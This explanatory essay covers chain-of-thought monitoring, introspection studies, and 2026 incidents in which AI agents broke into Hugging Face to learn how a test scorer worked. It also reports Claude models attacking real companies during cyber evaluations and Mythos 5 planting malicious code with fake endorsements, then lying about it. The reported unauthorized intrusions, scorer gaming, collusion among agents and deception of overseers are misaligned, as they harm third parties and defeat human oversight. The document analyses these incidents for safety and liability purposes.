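*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why a model's chain of thought can reveal more than its final answer. Developers use reinforcement learning to reward good answers, so the model learns to leave some things out of them, possibly including an intention to misbehave. If nobody rewards or penalizes the chain of thought directly, those things may still appear there.

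Rewarding good-sounding reasoning would weaken this evidence. A model can raise its score by changing what it does or by changing only what it writes, and a grader that reads the text may be unable to tell the difference. Suppose that, after such training, the model in the earlier example relies on hints just as often but mentions them in only 3 percent of those cases. A chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint would then leave the probability that the model relied on it at almost exactly 50 percent, so the omission would be almost no evidence either way.

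For this reason, OpenAI aims to keep the chain of thought away from automated graders during reinforcement learning. But according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, graders did see the chain of thought in some of the training for recent OpenAI models. OpenAI published evidence that this had not damaged its ability to monitor the models, and the reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

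Even ordinary reinforcement learning might change the chain of thought indirectly. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* measures how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behavior, such as deception. It found no meaningful loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning at the scale OpenAI was then using. Models that thought for longer were usually easier to monitor, and asking follow-up questions helped further. These results support using the chain of thought to catch misbehavior, but a monitor can predict that a model will deceive someone without knowing what the model is trying to achieve.

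### Can a model look inward?

A language model might also be able to introspect, meaning to report an internal state using information that an outside observer of its behavior does not have. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the evidence as mixed. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations. It did better than a second model trained on records of the first model's behavior, which suggests that the first model had information the second lacked. However, Song and colleagues asked models about language, for example whether a sentence was grammatical, and found that a model's answers matched the probabilities it gave to sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

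A model's reports about its learned policies are closer to reports of intention. Developers can train a model to follow a policy that nobody has described to it, and *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites studies in which models could sometimes describe the policy. The paper also warns that a model can be right about itself without real access to its internal states.

Lindsey tested for such access more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Researchers identify a pattern of activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept, then add it to the model's activity in some trials and not in others, which serve as controls. In the version in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers tell the model that half the trials contain an injected "thought" and ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.

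Lindsey found that models could sometimes tell when a concept had been injected and name it. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, detected the concept of "all caps" before it had written anything odd from which it could have inferred the injection. But in the same report it also described the concept as "overly intense", which Lindsey thinks may have been an embellishment with no basis in the model's internal state.

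*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets out Lindsey's criteria for an introspective report. The report must be accurate and must change if the internal state changes. The model must not simply infer the state from its own earlier output. It must also represent the state to itself rather than just translating it directly into words.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that Lindsey's conclusion is too strong. The researchers gave four models with publicly available weights another kind of unusual trial, which they call gaslighting. The models frequently mistook it for an injection, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two, so they may have detected only that something was strange.

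Training models to report their internal states does not necessarily solve the problem. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* that after ordinary training, a model's reports could rely on signals that accompany the state but have no causal connection with it. The reports became more accurate when the researchers altered the state during training and taught the model to report the altered value. *Don't Ask* (2026) found that models can use information about their internal states when they rate them on a numerical scale, but that the question itself changes those states. It concludes that we should not use such ratings unless we can show that they track the state as it was before the question.

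Detecting an injected word is also much simpler than knowing why one chose a plan. But a stated plan can be useful evidence even if the system cannot introspect, because we can test whether the plan controls what the system does. *Lie to Me* describes experiments in which researchers cut short Claude models' reasoning, paraphrased it, or inserted mistakes into it to see how much the answer depended on it. Researchers could do the same to the agent at the pump. If it writes that it will use the clean well because the other one is poisoned, they can change the sentence to name the poisoned well instead. If the agent then pumps from the poisoned well, the written plan was guiding it. If it still uses the clean well, something other than that sentence is controlling the pump.

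## Judging what artificial agents do

People may judge an artificial agent that keeps pumping poisoned water into a house differently from a man who does the same. *How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) compares judgments of people and machines in more than 80 experiments with nearly 6,000 people in the United States. Participants read short stories, most of which end badly. The stories were identical except that some participants read that a person had done the act and others that a machine had.

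In one story, a tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people. The person or machine in charge can either save half the town for certain or try to evacuate everyone, with a 50 percent chance of success. Either plan saves 5,000 people on average if a failed evacuation saves no one. The evacuation fails. People judged a human who had attempted it more favorably than a machine that had. In another story, a driver swerves to avoid a falling tree and injures a pedestrian. People saw the injury as more intentional when the driver was a machine. But they judged humans more harshly than machines for discriminating against job or university applicants.

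To find a pattern across the stories, Hidalgo and colleagues used more than 27,000 responses to predict how wrong people would find an act. Apart from a constant, their equation is

wrongness = *aH* + *bI* + *cHI*

where *H* is how harmful people thought the act was and *I* is how intentional they thought it was. Both run from 0 to 1. So does wrongness, with 0.5 meaning neither right nor wrong.

| Who acts | Harm (*a*) | Intention (*b*) | Harm × intention (*c*) |
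|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0.345 | −0.168 | 0.303 |
| Human | 0.182 | −0.163 | 0.513 |

When an act is completely unintentional, increasing its harm from none to the maximum adds 0.345 to how wrong people judge it to be if a machine did it, and 0.182 if a human did. When an act has a harm of 0.9, going from no intention to full intention adds about 0.30 for a human and about 0.10 for a machine. Hidalgo and colleagues conclude that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes, though they call this a simplification.

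It is quite a large simplification, because harm alone explains over 40 percent of the variation in wrongness for humans as well as machines, and adding intention raises this only to 48 percent for humans and 43 percent for machines. Intention matters mainly in combination with harm, since people find an intentional act very wrong if it is harmful and very right if it is helpful. The equation is therefore closer to Nagel's multiplication of fault and outcome than to the averaging rule.

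The equation also uses perceived harm and perceived intention as fixed inputs, although both change when a machine replaces the human in a story. Hidalgo and colleagues call this a "heroic assumption", meaning one that even those who make it think is untrue. The psychologist Bertram Malle had found that people blame a human for turning a trolley onto one person and a robot for not turning it. This well-known result did not clearly hold up when Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 711 people. They found that 21 percent thought the robot was wrong to turn the trolley and 27 percent thought it was wrong not to, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

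### Why a capable machine seems more like a person

People may judge machines differently from humans because they think machines have different minds. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, tested this with 625 people in the United Kingdom. They read nine stories about Alice, who was either a human or one of four machines. The descriptions gave the machines different levels of agency (the ability to plan and act) and experience (the ability to feel).

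Describing Alice as having more agency brought judgments of the machine closer to judgments of a human, but describing her as having more experience had no reliable effect. The table applies the study's equations to two extreme cases.

| Alice | Severe accident (harm 1, intention 0) | Severe deliberate harm (harm 1, intention 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Machine with high agency | 0.41 | 0.95 |
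| Machine with low agency | 0.58 | 0.80 |

The result for accidents is the more secure of the two. The equations come from the simpler of two analyses. In the other analysis, which allows for constant differences between participants, agency still makes harm count for less in accidents, but it makes intention count for more only when harm is above about 0.79. Below that, it makes intention count for less.

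Zhang and colleagues point out that a company could use such findings to steer public opinion. After an accident, for example, it might describe its product as a capable agent to make people more forgiving. Participants in both studies reacted to brief stories, and neither study shows how people respond to agents that write out their reasoning at length, as the agents in the following incidents did.

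### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into its systems while taking ExploitGym, a test of how well they can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

Later that month, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to the test, and that OpenAI said they had no malicious intent. In August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) gave a different account of the motive in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 percent seemed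 to be looking mainly for information about how the test's automatic scorer worked, and about 30 percent mainly for solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete in the intended way. They had already worked out the answers by another route, but they believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify them for cheating. Hundreds of agents attacked a company to remove this obstacle. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the answers they had.

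Many of the agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent refused to take part. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using credentials it was not authorized to use.

The agents' next actions fit the account of their motive. The agent that had organized much of the earlier work on cheating the scorer hoped Hugging Face's systems would be connected to the programs in the test. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. An agent that wanted to damage Hugging Face would have had no reason to lose interest then. Breaking in was therefore a means of passing the test, and most of the harm to the company was a side effect.

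The percentages are less certain than this general picture. GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model that also ran some of the agents in the attack, sorted the agents by motive. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check its classifications in detail. They worry that the model was too charitable to the agents, and they cannot rule out that it lied. The motives also overlapped, since 97 of the 100 agents showed some interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records. The July account was probably incomplete rather than false.

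### Real companies in a simulated exercise

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic looked through 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. Each model's task was to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the tests.

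The models had similar aims, but they reacted differently when there were signs that their targets were real.

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. In all four runs it eventually recognized that the company's system was real, and in two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. It continued every time, and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of company data.
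- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package in a public registry. It wrote that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. The package ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used that company's credentials to go further into its systems.
- **An internal research model** broke into a company's application, concluded that the company was real, and stopped.

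Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, and says it saw no model pursuing a goal of its own. That is a reasonable description of the research model, but it is too generous to Opus 4.7, which knew what it was attacking. Mythos 5 is harder to judge. Part of its evidence that it was in a simulation was that the computers' clocks showed 2026, which was the correct year. It also looked for a phone number, and for money to pay for one, so that it could open the accounts it needed. Anthropic itself says this behavior fell short of what it wants, whatever the model believed.

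Anthropic notes that the newest of the three models behaved best, but the models were in different situations, so this is weak evidence of improvement. A fairer test would put all three in the same sealed environment, give them the same signs that a target was real, and see which stopped.

### An attempt that failed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behavior in its own tests. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented people to recommend the change. A human maintainer noticed the code and rejected it.

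According to The Record, after the agent was exposed, it removed evidence from the project's history and claimed that it had included the malicious content by accident. It then arranged more fake endorsements and timed them to look independent. Its reasoning contradicted its public account of its intentions. By contrast, Greenblatt says that the agents in the Hugging Face attack rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they worked hard to deceive a scorer.

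The lie shows that Mythos 5 was trying to get its code accepted, but not that it knew it was lying to a person, because an agent that thought the maintainer was simulated might have told the same lie. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, AISI says it is unsure how far the model recognized that it was acting against real people. AISI knows of no real-world harm from the attempt.

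### How the standards rank them

By the actual-consequences standard, the attempt on the open-source project was the least serious of these cases, because it only wasted the maintainer's time. It might have been the most serious if the maintainer had been less careful.

Judging an agent by expected value does not depend on how careful the maintainer turned out to be. It also does not excuse an agent merely because it says it thought everything was simulated. Suppose that winning an exercise has a value of 1 and attacking a real company has a value of −1,000. The attack then has a negative expected value unless the agent can be more than 99.9 percent sure that the company is not real. Anthropic's statement that there was no internet access was good evidence at first, but an agent that has just registered with a working email provider can no longer be that sure.

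Applying the intended-consequences standard or the averaging rule requires knowing what each agent was aiming at, and therefore what it believed. Suppose again that passing a test is worth 1. The agents at Hugging Face meant to read private data, which counts as −20, and the harm from the whole attack counts as −100. The harm from Mythos 5's package counts as −40, though Mythos 5 apparently meant only to win a game. The code that the maintainer rejected would have done harm counted as −60. These figures are invented, and only their order matters.

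| Case | Intended value | Actual value | Average at *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at Hugging Face | −19 | −100 | −59.5 |
| Mythos 5's package | 1 | −40 | −19.5 |
| Rejected code, if Mythos 5 thought the project was simulated | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Rejected code, if Mythos 5 knew the project was real | −59 | 0 | −29.5 |

Under both rules, the verdict on the rejected code depends on a belief that AISI could not establish, so applying either one requires a guess. Under the averaging rule, the code was either worse than the package or slightly better than doing nothing. Under the intended-consequences standard, it was either the worst of the cases or no worse than an ordinary attempt to pass a test.

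The intended-consequences standard is also too lenient on the agents at Hugging Face. It counts the private data they meant to read, but not the exposed credentials, the interrupted work or the cost of removing the agents from the company's systems, because none of these helped them understand the scorer. The agents are like Carol, who served the rotten meat and hoped nobody would get sick.

### Compensation, correction and deployment

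Somebody who has to act on one of these incidents rarely needs a single ranking. The security company whose credentials Mythos 5 took has the same losses whether the model was malicious, reckless or convinced that it was playing a game, and the company's compensation should depend on those losses. The maintainer who rejected the code has little to claim, however bad the agent's aim was.

Developers who want to prevent a repeat do need to know the aim, because different aims call for different remedies. If the agents attacked Hugging Face to find answers, OpenAI could remove much of the temptation by keeping answers out of places where agents might look. That would do little to stop agents that already have the answers and want to know how the scorer will treat them. For those agents, removing the impossible tasks from the test or training agents to report that a task is impossible would help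 more. Similarly, cutting off internet access would have prevented all three of Anthropic's incidents, but it would not change whatever led Opus 4.7 to continue after it recognized a real company.

In one respect, aims matter more for software than for people, because copies of a model share whatever training gave them their aims, whereas an employee willing to break into another company to pass a test may have colleagues who would refuse. About 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of a single research model, and over 90 percent of the agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. Mythos 5 tried to spread malicious code in both Anthropic's tests and AISI's. When a failed attempt reveals an aim like this, developers have as much reason to correct it as if the attempt had succeeded.

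Whoever decides whether to deploy a system needs to know its expected harm, which depends on how often it does something dangerous, how often other safeguards fail to stop it, and how much damage results. In 122 runs, AISI saw one attempt to plant code in a project. Suppose that maintainers miss one such attempt in 20 and that each success costs $1 million. The expected cost is then $1 million ÷ (122 × 20), or about $410 per run. At 10,000 runs a day, that is about $4.1 million a day, even though the only attempt so far did no harm. Because this estimate is based on one attempt, the true rate could be several times higher or lower. AISI's agents were working on difficult security challenges, so the rate in ordinary office work might be far lower.

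These purposes are connected because an agent's aim is evidence of what it will do in untested situations. But a company can estimate expected harm from an agent's behavior alone, without waiting for philosophers to agree on whether the agent has intentions.

### The system, its developer and its user

In the Singapore case about automated trades, the court could look to the programmer's intention because his programs were predictable. But nobody at OpenAI intended an attack on Hugging Face or wrote instructions for one. The researchers intended to measure what their models could do, and they instructed the agents to use only one particular flaw in each program. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

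A developer may have foreseen a harm, or been able to foresee it, without intending it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. When it missed signs it should have noticed, OpenAI was like Bob, who would have seen the rot on the hamburger if he had been paying attention. When it noticed signs but did too little, it was more like Carol. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI paused some tests in early July, after an investigation into agents that had gained administrator access to one of its internal systems. It dealt with that vulnerability and restarted the tests on July 7, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI later called the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security.

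Anthropic's instructions were different because they did tell the models to break into something. Anthropic and its partner intended the models to attack a simulated machine, but the models attacked a real one. The models' aim matched that of the people instructing them until the models had reason to think the target was real.

In these tests the developers, sometimes with a partner, were also the users. In ordinary use the developer, the user and the agent may each have different intentions. Suppose a shopkeeper asks an agent to find out what a rival charges, and the agent breaks into the rival's computer to read a price list. The shopkeeper intends to learn the prices, the developer intends to sell a useful assistant, and only the agent intends the break-in. If the shopkeeper had asked for the break-in, he would have intended it too, and the developer would have to explain why the agent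 obeyed. Looking only at the user's intentions would miss the first kind of case. AISI warns that harm can come both from capable agents that exceed their authority and from people who misuse them.

### Risky agents and the people behind them

Hidalgo and colleagues note that humans are responsible for what machines do, but that it is difficult to decide which humans. The law has several ways to decide. A manufacturer is negligent if it fails to take proper care against a foreseeable risk or to warn people about it, and reckless if it knows of the risk or avoids finding out. Under vicarious liability, one party is responsible for what another does, as an owner is for a dog or an employer is for a driver.

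Legal liability often depends on what someone intended or knew. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that if AI systems have no intentions, companies might escape liability by having software do what would be unlawful for an employee to do deliberately. They would prevent this by applying objective standards. The law could presume that a system intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, require reasonable care, or impose strict liability, under which the victim does not have to prove fault. In each case, the people and companies that design, deploy and use the system would have to meet the standard.

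Ayres and Balkin use defamation as an example. American law makes it hard for public figures to win a defamation case unless the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. This protects people who might otherwise be afraid to discuss public affairs. A program has no such fear and no freedom to protect, so Ayres and Balkin compare it to a defective product rather than a careless journalist.

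A functionalist will object that some systems do have intentions, at least in the sense that matters for predicting what they do. Ayres and Balkin claim only that current systems lack human-like intentions, and their proposal doesn't depend on even this claim, because a court can hold a company to a standard of reasonable care whether or not its software intended anything.

Another objection is that presuming intention from foreseeable results ignores the difference between means and side effects. English law gave up a similar presumption for human defendants in 1967 because courts could use it to convict people of intending results they had never thought of. That would be unjust to a person who might go to prison. It is hard to see how it would be unjust to a program in the same way, but the company that pays the damages might object if the law also presumed that the company intended the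 harm. The presumption should therefore apply only to the system, and the company's own intention should be proved separately.

It is also unclear what counts as reasonable care for a system that can do things no employee could. A court could compare the system with others. The research model that stopped when it recognized a real company is some evidence that developers can build agents that stop in such cases. An agent's aims would then matter again, as evidence of whether a safer design was available.

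California has adopted part of this approach. Its law AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault. A developer therefore cannot argue in court that its agent's choice was the real cause of the harm, which is how most people would see the wife's choice in the steak knives case.

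The European Union's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, goes further for the harms it covers. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. When a case is technically very complex, a court can sometimes presume that the product was defective. The directive as adopted applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Even if it had already applied, it would not have helped Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under it and the research model behind most of the attack was never meant to become a product. A company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other law, such as negligence, where what OpenAI could have foreseen would matter more than what its agents intended.
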